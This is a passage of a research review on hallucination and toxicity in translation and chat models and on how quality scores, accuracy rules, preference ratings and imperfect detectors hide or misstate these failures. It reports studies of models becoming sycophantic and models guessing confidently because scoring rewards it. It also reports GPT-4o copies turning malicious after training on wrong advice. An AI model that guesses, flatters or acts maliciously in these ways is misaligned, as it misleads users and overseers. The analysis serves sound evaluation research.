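In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite order, first finding hallucinations and then searching them for listed toxic words. They tested the M2M-100 family of translation models on Wikipedia sentences in 64 directions to and from English. Their rule for detached translations was much stricter than the 40% cut-off. They set the source-contribution threshold so that only 0.02% of translations between well-resourced languages fell below it.

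Toxic words appeared mainly when the models translated from English into languages with little training data. In Tamil, more than one in eight hallucinations contained a toxic word. That is well above the highest rate of added toxicity that Costa-jussà and colleagues found in any language they analysed, which suggests a link between hallucination and toxicity, although the systems and sentences were different. The Tamil figure may include false alarms, because splitting text at spaces and punctuation doesn't reliably separate Tamil words, which makes the word lists hard to apply. Costa-jussà and colleagues had left Tamil out for this reason.

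The toxic hallucinations were very similar, and different models produced the same ones for several unrelated sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches among the reference translations in the web data that the models' training set came from. The models had probably learned these sentences from bad translation pairs and produced them when they had little other information to use.

This could explain why reducing hallucinations didn't necessarily remove the toxic ones. For languages with little training data, the average hallucination rate fell from 15.2% for the smallest M2M model to 11.2% for the largest, but toxic hallucinations did not necessarily become less common. SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest one, had a rate of 2.4%, yet it copied toxic hallucinations from that model.

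### Toxicity and translation quality

Across the languages in Costa-jussà and colleagues' study, those with better translations did not reliably have less added toxicity. The correlation was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.23 to 0.12. Even at −0.23, translation quality would account for only about 5% of the variation in added toxicity.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because toxicity and translation quality were measured on different text. The team measured toxicity on HolisticBias, which has no reference translations, so they measured quality on FLORES-200 with chrF, which compares short character sequences in a translation and a reference. A system could translate Wikipedia well but descriptions of people poorly. Differences between the word lists could also hide a real relationship, because translations into a language with an incomplete list will appear less toxic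 than they are.

Hallucination was much more closely related to quality than toxicity was. For the three M2M models, Guerreiro and colleagues report correlations of −0.79 to −0.83 between a language pair's hallucination rate and its average score on COMET-22, a learned quality metric, with both measured on the same sentences. Part of this relationship comes from their method, which excluded suspected hallucinations that scored well on other quality measures. Still, the contrast suggests that a language's average quality score, which can hide any rare failure, is an especially poor guide to toxicity.

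### Does training against one failure change the other?

If hallucination and toxicity had mostly the same causes, training that reduced one should usually reduce the other. Costa-jussà and colleagues ran a small test of a toxicity remedy by training separate translation systems for the same eight output languages, with and without training pairs whose translation contained more toxic words than the source. Filtering out those pairs reduced the number of translations flagged for toxicity from 2,320 to 247 in Spanish and from 3,697 to 70 in Kinyarwanda. Quality changed by no more than half a chrF point in seven of the eight languages. In the eighth, French, it rose by an implausible 16 points, so the unfiltered score may be wrong. The team did not measure hallucination in these systems, so we don't know whether filtering reduced it too.

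An early study of chat training found that hallucination and toxicity could change separately. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. Toxicity, as scored by Perspective API, barely changed, but accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%. The first stage of training taught the models to imitate the preferred answers, some of which were toxic by the same measure. Perspective scored 5.7% of the preferred answers above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones.

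TruthfulQA is an imperfect measure of hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that it measures factuality instead, because models' errors on it often come from human misconceptions in their training data. Repeating such a misconception still counts as hallucination if the term covers any factual error. Even by that definition, the multiple-choice version that Li and colleagues used doesn't measure how often a model makes false claims in text it generates.

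More recently, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier tone makes models less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, they trained five chat models on real conversations with the answers rewritten to sound warmer. The share of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before. After training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, three of the models stayed about as accurate as before or improved.

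Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a larger set of conversations, including a version of the set that kept the original answers. Training on the original answers reduced reliability about as much as training on the warm ones. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of comparison, because original ChatGPT answers differ from answers rewritten to be brief and neutral. The cold-style test also used larger models.

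A plain answer can be neither warm nor toxic, so measuring warmth doesn't measure toxicity. Shi and colleagues' results are more useful here because they also include how often GPT-4o judged the models' responses safe. TruthfulQA accuracy didn't rise in any of the 15 fine-tuned versions of the three models. The share of safe responses fell in ten versions and rose in five, and accuracy fell in four of those five. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 81% to 87% safe responses while its accuracy dropped from 74% to 68%. Many of the other changes were only two or three points and could be due to chance.

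Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained models directly for factual accuracy in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They started with pairs of preferred and rejected answers and swapped the two when only the preferred answer contained a hallucination. They also gave more weight in training to pairs in which only one answer was factual. The hallucination rate fell in six of seven models, including a drop from 42% to 8% in Qwen3-8B. Preference training without these changes raised the rate in five of the seven. GPT-4o-mini supplied the factuality labels for training and also graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates as factual.

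Chaduvula and colleagues also report that their method improved refusals of harmful requests, but they support this with example responses rather than a measured rate. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in Llama-3-8B, where changes that made the model more truthful also weakened its refusals. Both results are about refusals rather than toxic language.

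The strongest evidence for a shared cause comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Copies trained on correct advice did not behave this way. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

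Wang and colleagues traced much of the change to one pattern in the model's internal activations, which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them. Training on false content can therefore make a model's answers malicious. But these models were trained on thousands of deliberately wrong answers, which is very different from making occasional factual mistakes. The grading also measured malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, not toxic language itself.

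## Why can a single quality score hide both failures?

A single quality score can hide hallucination and toxicity because it averages rare failures with many good outputs. The underlying metric may also change little when an output is hallucinated or toxic, the scoring rule may reward guessing, and human raters may prefer confident, fluent text to accurate text. These problems need different remedies. A more sensitive metric won't stop an average from hiding rare failures, for example, and fixing both the metric and the averaging won't help if guessing still scores higher than admitting ignorance.

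### Rare failures barely change an average

Suppose two systems translate the same 1,000 sentences, and a metric scores each translation from 0 to 1. System A never hallucinates. System B hallucinates on five sentences but translates most of the others slightly better than System A does.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on sound translations | 0.850 (1,000 sentences) | 0.858 (995 sentences) |
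| Score on hallucinations | – | 0.20 (5 sentences) |
| Mean score | 0.850 | 0.855 |

System B ranks higher even though the metric gave its five hallucinations very poor scores. The hallucinations lowered B's mean by only 0.003, less than half of B's advantage over A on the other sentences. Even if each hallucination had scored 0, B's mean would have been 0.854. With each hallucination scoring 0.20, B could hallucinate 12 times and still rank above A.

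Some users would be right to prefer System B. Someone skimming foreign news might accept five absurd sentences in exchange for slightly better translations everywhere else, but a hospital translating instructions for patients probably wouldn't. The mean weighs hallucinations against small gains the same way for both. In this example, one hallucination cancels out a gain of 0.008 on each of about 82 other sentences.

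Hallucinations can be much rarer than this. *XCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study that found only five in more than 100,000 translations by Microsoft's commercial system. At that rate, about 95% of test sets with 1,000 sentences would contain no hallucinations, so no metric could reveal the problem on those sets.

The same arithmetic applies to toxicity. In Costa-jussà and colleagues' study of NLLB-200, an average of 0.36% of translations contained added toxic words. If a metric scored each of those translations 0 instead of 0.85, the mean would fall by about 0.003. The drop would probably be even smaller in practice, because a toxic mistranslation may change only one word. This may partly explain why translation quality had almost no correlation with added toxicity across languages.

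Averages can also hide errors that appear only when a model answers the same question many times. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. A model that answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time looks nearly perfect on average, but if its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row.

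### Some metrics barely react to bad translations

COMET is a widely used family of translation metrics, trained to predict the scores people would give. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests the 2022 version on blank lines and on well-written sentences unrelated to the source. The table compares average scores for these two inputs with scores for a real translation system.

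| Output | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translations | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Blank lines | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |

A human rater should give a blank translation a score of 0, because it conveys none of the source's meaning. The metric COMET gave blank lines and unrelated sentences about 40% to 50% of a real translation's score. In a few cases, a blank line scored higher than the real translation of the same sentence. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that COMET's training data probably contained no blank translations.

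On average, COMET scored real translations far above the other outputs, so its scores reflected the failure. But its high scores for bad output make the averaging problem worse. If the English-to-German system left 1% of its translations blank, its mean score would fall only from 0.837 to 0.832.

Text in the wrong language could score even higher. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced Russian translations with Ukrainian translations of the same sentences, the average score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. A system that gave users Ukrainian instead of Russian 10% of the time would therefore lose less than 0.006 from its average score. Chinese translations in place of Russian ones averaged 0.536, still higher than the 0.463 average for unrelated sentences in Russian.

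Differences in software can change a score more than these effects do. An outdated version of the COMET package scored the English-to-Chinese translations 0.911 instead of 0.862, which is about as large a change as leaving a tenth of the translations blank would cause.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to 0 for blank or wrong-language output before averaging, and checking the results with a metric that compares the wording with a reference translation. These steps catch failures that a simple program can recognize, but they wouldn't catch a fluent sentence about a hotel when the source is about ticket prices.

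Researchers use challenge sets to find which errors a metric misses. Moghe (2024), in *Segment-level Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, describes ACES, a challenge set that pairs good translations with incorrect ones. A metric passes an example if it scores the good translation higher. ACES covers 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error, from changed characters to mistakes that take real-world knowledge to notice.

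In tests of 47 metrics on ACES, different families of metrics had trouble with different errors, and methods based on large language models were not reliable either. Many metrics ignored the source sentence and favoured translations that shared words with the reference. That is a serious weakness for detecting hallucinations, which requires checking whether each detail came from the source. The main categories in ACES include additions, omissions, mistranslations and output in the wrong language, but not toxicity. A metric could therefore do well on ACES even if it penalized an added insult little more than any other wrong word.

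Metrics can improve when developers train them on the failures they miss. The developers of xCOMET, a 2023 successor to COMET, added artificial hallucinations to its training data. They repeated phrases in some good translations and replaced others with unrelated sentences. They then tested xCOMET on the 3,415 German-to-English translations that professional translators had labelled in 2022. The table shows how well three settings ranked hallucinations below the other translations, measured by AUC.

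| Metric | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.829 | 0.878 | 0.883 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.890 | 0.964 | 0.844 |
| xCOMET-XXL, without a reference translation | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.866 |

xCOMET-XXL gave more than 90% of the fully detached hallucinations a score below 10 out of 100. An older metric, COMET-QE, had missed nearly all of these in the original study. Insensitivity to hallucinations is therefore a weakness of particular metrics, not of translation metrics in general. The improvement was not uniform, however, as xCOMET-XXL did worse than COMET-22 on oscillatory hallucinations.

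xCOMET was less reliable on smaller errors. Its developers inserted errors into Chinese-to-English translations that had seemed error-free. The largest version found nothing wrong in 2.9% of those with a changed number, 6.9% of those with a changed name and 10.7% of those with added text. Changed numbers and names typically lowered the score by about 20 points out of 100. A fluent translation with the wrong medicine dose could therefore still outscore a clumsy but accurate one.

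These tests cover metrics from 2023 and earlier, and none of the tests measured how the metrics respond to toxic words. A developer can check a newer metric with little effort by using it to score blank lines, unrelated sentences, and pairs of translations that differ only in one toxic word.

### Accuracy scores reward guessing

Many question-answering benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that guessing is always the best strategy under this rule, because a guess might be right and a wrong guess loses no points.

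A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p − L(1 − p)

The model should answer only if this is greater than 0, which means

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
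|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% |
| 1 | Above 50% |
| 3 | Above 75% |
| 9 | Above 90% |

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a wrong answer scores 0 but "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the penalty matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports these results for them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

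| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts L points, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L, so GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks higher whenever L is more than about 0.04.

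Kalai and colleagues found the same order when they ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini themselves. When they then told both models that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test was evidently due to caution rather than lack of knowledge. The caution was sensible, because only about one in ten of the extra answers was correct, and GPT-5-mini's error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

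Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which include the scoring rule in each question so that a model doesn't have to infer how much an error matters. Testers can also see whether its answers become more cautious as the penalty rises. This seems fairer than adding a hidden penalty afterwards, since no single penalty suits both a pub quiz and a question about a lift's weight limit.

Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from using methods that reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

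The problem is common. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was small. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reached the same conclusion.

The case that accuracy scores reward guessing is very strong because it follows from simple arithmetic. It is harder to show how much of the hallucination in current models these scores have caused. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so developers don't always follow the incentive. An error penalty also affects only answers that a model is unsure of, so a model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will still state it under a penalty of 9.

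Training experiments provide more direct evidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training models to reason with rewards only for correct answers often makes them worse at judging their own confidence and can increase wrong answers on other kinds of question. The remedy it tests is to have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and to subtract a penalty that depends on q:

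reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer has a reward of −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly. In the experiments, this reward improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and correctness.

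Errors need to be counted even when a model states its confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have a perfect calibration score. Its answers would still mislead readers who ignored the confidence figure.

Accuracy has a simpler weakness for toxicity. It ignores tone, so a correct answer that insults the user earns full marks.

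### A benchmark that counts errors and abstentions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Its main score runs from −100 to 100 and is 0 when a model gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, reported that when it came out in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall score because it hallucinated less. The best models scored only slightly above 0.

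A revised version from October 2026 leaves out questions that had become too easy. On 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first for accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the net score, with 54. The table adds the shares of correct, wrong and other answers implied by the published figures, which are rounded, so the shares are approximate.

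| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. A user can work this out from the separate shares of correct and wrong answers, but not from accuracy or the net score alone.

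The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that were not fully correct. It measures what a model does when it can't answer correctly, not how often a user will see a false answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% and Claude Fable 5.1's is about 69%, even though only about 22% of all Claude Fable 5.1's answers were wrong. A model that answered 95% of questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a rate of 100%.

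### Preference ratings may reward confident errors

Developers also compare models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The Arena leaderboard turns such votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic's best rating in March 2026 as 1,503 and OpenAI's as 1,481. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes. If a writing style won 55% of votes between otherwise equal answers, it would be worth about 35 points, which is more than Anthropic's lead. A small stylistic advantage could therefore hide a real difference in accuracy.

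People can reward accuracy only if they know or check the facts. Suppose one answer is true and cautious, and the other is false and confident. If 10% of voters check the facts and choose the true answer, while 60% of the others prefer the confident one, the true answer gets only 46% of the votes.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this happens in training too. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. If the reward model favours confidence and fluency, the language model will learn to sound confident instead of being accurate. This is plausible, but the paper asserts that reward models favour confidence without testing whether they do.

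Li and colleagues found that TruthfulQA accuracy dropped after preference training, and Chaduvula and colleagues found that hallucination rose in most of their models. Both results fit the argument, but neither shows that confident wording was the cause, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on averaging or guessing.

Written grading instructions can create a similar bias even without human raters. WildBench uses language models to grade answers to real users' questions on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, fair answers with problems such as hallucinations get a 5 or 6, and poor answers that don't help the user get a 3 or 4. As Kalai and colleagues note, "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts.

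Preference ratings are probably better at detecting toxicity than hallucination, because voters can recognize an insult without checking any facts. In Li and colleagues' training data, Perspective flagged slightly fewer of the preferred answers than of the rejected ones. But some voters may enjoy a rude joke, and the people it insults may not be among the voters. A rare insult would also have little effect on a rating based on thousands of votes.

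### The case for one score

Developers deciding whether to release a model, and customers choosing between systems, must eventually weigh accuracy against errors and abuse. A single score with published weights lets readers see how those were weighed. It also makes selective reporting harder. If two equally good models are compared on ten independent measures, each has a 99.9% chance of leading on at least one, which its developer can advertise.

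A single score can account for hallucination. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinated answers (one minus the benchmark's hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. With these weights, Claude Fable 5.1's higher accuracy would be worth about 0.9 index points, and Gemini 4 Carbon's lower hallucination rate about 2.9. The index therefore substantially rewards abstaining.

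But other users might reasonably choose different weights, and the total doesn't show whether a model gained points by knowing more or by guessing less. The index covers knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, so a model that became more abusive would probably lose no points.

Developers can decide whether to release a system without relying on a single score. They could set a maximum rate for each failure and use the average score only to choose among systems that stay within the limits. Suppose the limits are one hallucination and one toxic output per 1,000 translations. System A would pass if its toxicity was also low enough, but System B, with five hallucinations, would fail however good its other translations were. This approach seems best when a failure can do serious harm, because better style can't make up for it. Developers should choose the limits and measures before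 they see the results, because otherwise they could adjust the limits until their model passes.

### Severity weights and separate reports

Professional evaluators of translations often mark each error and grade its severity. Guerreiro and colleagues use a version of this scheme in xCOMET, with

score = 1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) / 25

The score can't go below 0. A translation with one critical error scores 0.60, and so does a translation with two major errors or ten minor ones. Severity weights are better than counting all errors equally, but an invented medical instruction still lowers the score only as much as ten small slips of style. If each of System B's five hallucinations counted as one critical error, together they would lower its mean score over 1,000 otherwise perfect translations by only 0.002.

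The labels are therefore more useful than the score computed from them. A developer who keeps them can report how many translations contained a critical error and how many of those errors were hallucinations or toxic words. Moghe similarly argues for metrics that predict error labels instead of scores. But automatic labels are still rough. Compared with professionals' error markings, xCOMET's had an average F1 of only 0.28, slightly better than GPT-4's 0.26.

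Another approach is to give an output no credit if it contains a serious failure. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a benchmark from the company Harvey, in which AI agents complete legal tasks. Work that meets every other requirement scores nothing if it contains a material hallucination. This prevents good formatting or thorough research from offsetting an invented fact in the same document. Averaging scores across documents can still hide these failures, so the benchmark would still need to report how many documents failed for this reason.

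HELM was an early attempt, in 2022, to report a language model's accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency separately, so readers could see when an accurate model was also more toxic. But HELM became so large that most readers now rely on shorter leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues examined its main one, HELM Capabilities, in June 2025. Four of its five tests, all except WildBench, gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". A broad evaluation can therefore report failures separately while its most visible summary leaves them out.

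Separate reporting need not be expensive. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives each model separate results for toxicity, truthfulness and bias, and running it on four models cost less than $2. The results are weak evidence, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and one of them, Claude Haiku, also served as the judge. Claude Haiku is also an outside service, so it could change between tests. Srikantha and colleagues rejected Perspective API partly for that reason.

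Developers' reports have begun to separate errors from abstentions. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 did so for SimpleQA. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that adds 1 for each correct answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues. This improves on accuracy, but a model that answers half of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest gets the same net score as one that answers three quarters correctly and the rest wrongly. Reporting the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers tell these models apart and apply their own penalty for errors, but toxic answers would still need a separate rate.

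## How can a failure rate be reported when the detector makes errors?

The share of outputs that a detector flags usually differs from the share that fail, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Researchers can correct the flagged share with a formula if they know the detector's recall and false-positive rate. They can also have people label a random sample of the outputs and use those labels to adjust the detector's count. Both methods depend on human labels for the kind of text being judged, and rare failures can require thousands of labels. Using error rates measured on other text can make the corrected estimate less accurate than the original one.

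### Correcting the flagged share

The detector in the running example, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, flagged 5.85% of outputs when only 1% were hallucinated. Reporting the flagged share as the hallucination rate would overstate the true rate nearly sixfold.

Let θ be the true failure rate, p the flagged share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Flags come from failing outputs and from sound ones, so

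p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

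The uncorrected share is too high when failures are rare and too low when they are common. For this detector, it is correct only when one third of outputs fail. If 60% failed, the detector would flag only 56% of all outputs.

The correction divides by r − f, so it magnifies any error in its inputs when the detector is poor. No formula can recover missed defects when the detector flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge with a recall of about 20% flagged nothing in one batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects.

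### Error rates from other text

Suppose a new model also hallucinates in 1% of its outputs, but the detector wrongly flags only 3% of its hallucination-free outputs, perhaps because the model's wording is plainer.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 3% |
| Flagged share | 5.85% | 3.87% |
| Corrected with the old model's error rates | 1% | −1.3% |
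| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 1% | 1% |

A negative rate is impossible, so a researcher who gets one can tell that something is wrong. If the false-positive rate had risen to 7% instead, the old correction would have given 3.3%, which is just as wrong but looks plausible. Some researchers set negative results to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when it uses the correction to count similar pairs of peer-review comments. Here, that would hide the error and make the new model look free of hallucinations.

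Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, got negative hallucination rates after correcting for an LLM judge's errors. Four language models recommended films, toys and local businesses, and a recommendation counted as hallucinated if it was not in the relevant catalogue. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 0.6% to 2.7% of each model's film recommendations as hallucinated. After correction, three of the four film rates were below zero.

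Ravikumar attributes this to having only three hallucinated films among the human labels. But the published figures imply that the judge caught all three, and that its only error was one false alarm among 40 real films. That error makes the measured false-positive rate 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four uncorrected rates, so labelling more real films would have helped most.

The toy results show how errors can cancel. The figures imply that the judge was wrong about 17 of 78 toys, but its overall rate was almost right because it made nine false alarms and missed eight hallucinations. The errors cancel only because about half of those toys were hallucinated. With the same error rates and a true rate of 20%, the judge would report about 36%.

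Precision measured on one dataset is even less safe to apply to another, because it changes with the failure rate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated hallucination rates in 30 languages by multiplying the flagged share by the detector's precision and dividing by its recall. In the running example, this gives 0.0585 × 0.154 / 0.90, or 1%, which is the correct rate. On a test set in which half of the outputs were hallucinated, the same detector would have a precision of 0.947, and using that figure instead would give an estimate of 6.2%.

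ul Islam and colleagues measured precision on answers into which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors. They had human labels for five of the languages, and rates based on those labels correlated well with rates based on GPT-4's (r = 0.83). But both sets of labels described the same altered answers. If natural answers contain fewer errors, the published averages of 7% to 12% of tokens are probably too high.

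Borrowed error rates can also reverse a comparison between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges mark answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the judges' uncorrected marks put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points for one judge and 22 for the other, and neither confidence interval for the difference included zero.

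The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one of them, Mistral Large, recall minus the false-positive rate was 0.09 on Gemma's and 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting a judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ widely between models.

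Even after a suitable correction, a result may be too uncertain to support a conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting for detector errors reduced a difference between two test conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which includes zero.

### How many labels rare failures need

Researchers could ignore the detector and have people label a random sample, but a small sample can miss a rare failure entirely. Suppose people read 300 random outputs and find no hallucinations. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be about 1%.

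As a rule of thumb, if n random outputs contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure per 1,000 outputs therefore takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure. NLLB-200 adds toxic words to an average of 0.36% of its translations, so a random sample of 300 would have a 34% chance of containing no added toxic words.

Measuring recall is even harder, because only failing outputs count toward it. At a failure rate of 1%, 1,000 random outputs contain about ten failures. If the detector catches nine of the ten, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%.

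### Weighting a sample enriched with failures

Researchers often label a larger share of the suspicious outputs than of the others so that they see enough failures. They must then weight each label by one divided by the output's chance of selection.

In the running example, the detector flagged 585 outputs and left 9,415 unflagged. Suppose people label 200 random outputs from each group and find 31 hallucinations among the flagged ones and none among the others. Each labelled output from the flagged group represents 585/200 ≈ 2.9 outputs, so the 31 hallucinations represent about 91 in the full collection, a rate of 0.9%. The unweighted rate, 31 of 400 or 7.8%, is too high because flagged outputs make up a much larger share of the labelled sample than of the collection.

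Each labelled output from the unflagged group stands for about 47 outputs. A single hallucination found there would raise the estimate from 0.9% to 1.4%. Weighting removes the bias that enriched sampling introduces, but the estimate can depend heavily on one or two labels.

Weighting made a large difference in Ravikumar's study, which labelled extra recommendations that seemed to be missing from the catalogues. Of the 201 labelled items, 36% were hallucinated, but the weighted estimate for the 1,200 recommendations they came from was 21%. A sample can also be unrepresentative because of how researchers combined its sources. Valjakka and colleagues drew about equally on three very different question sets, so they describe their labelled answers as a way to compare labelling methods, not to estimate how common hallucination is.

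Weighting can't help if some outputs had no chance of selection. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, used a language model to label more than 124,000 conversations between software developers. A second classifier picked out the labels most likely to be wrong, and people reviewed those, about 1.5% of the total. In an earlier test on 898 conversations, this classifier had found 69% of the wrong labels. Targeted review improves labels with little human effort, but it doesn't measure how many errors remain among the unreviewed conversations. Reviewing a small random sample of those conversations would give an estimate.

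Some newer methods generate extra failures instead of searching for them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written outputs that seem likely to end in failure, then weights the results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimated failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 from batches of 1,024 labelled outputs. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures for most of these rates. But ALE's estimates could be far too high when a single rare failure with a large weight dominated the result. The tests also used code that a program could check, which is much easier to label than hallucination or toxicity.

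### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine many automatic labels with a few human ones, without separately estimating the detector's recall and false-positive rate. A researcher could use it to estimate the hallucination rate in a large collection of answers.

1. The detector labels 20,000 answers and flags 24% of them.
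2. People label another 500, chosen at random from the same collection. They mark 110 as hallucinated, or 22%.
3. The detector labels the same 500 and flags 130, or 26%. It therefore overstates the rate by 4 percentage points on this sample.
4. The researcher subtracts the 4 points from 24%, for an estimate of 20%.

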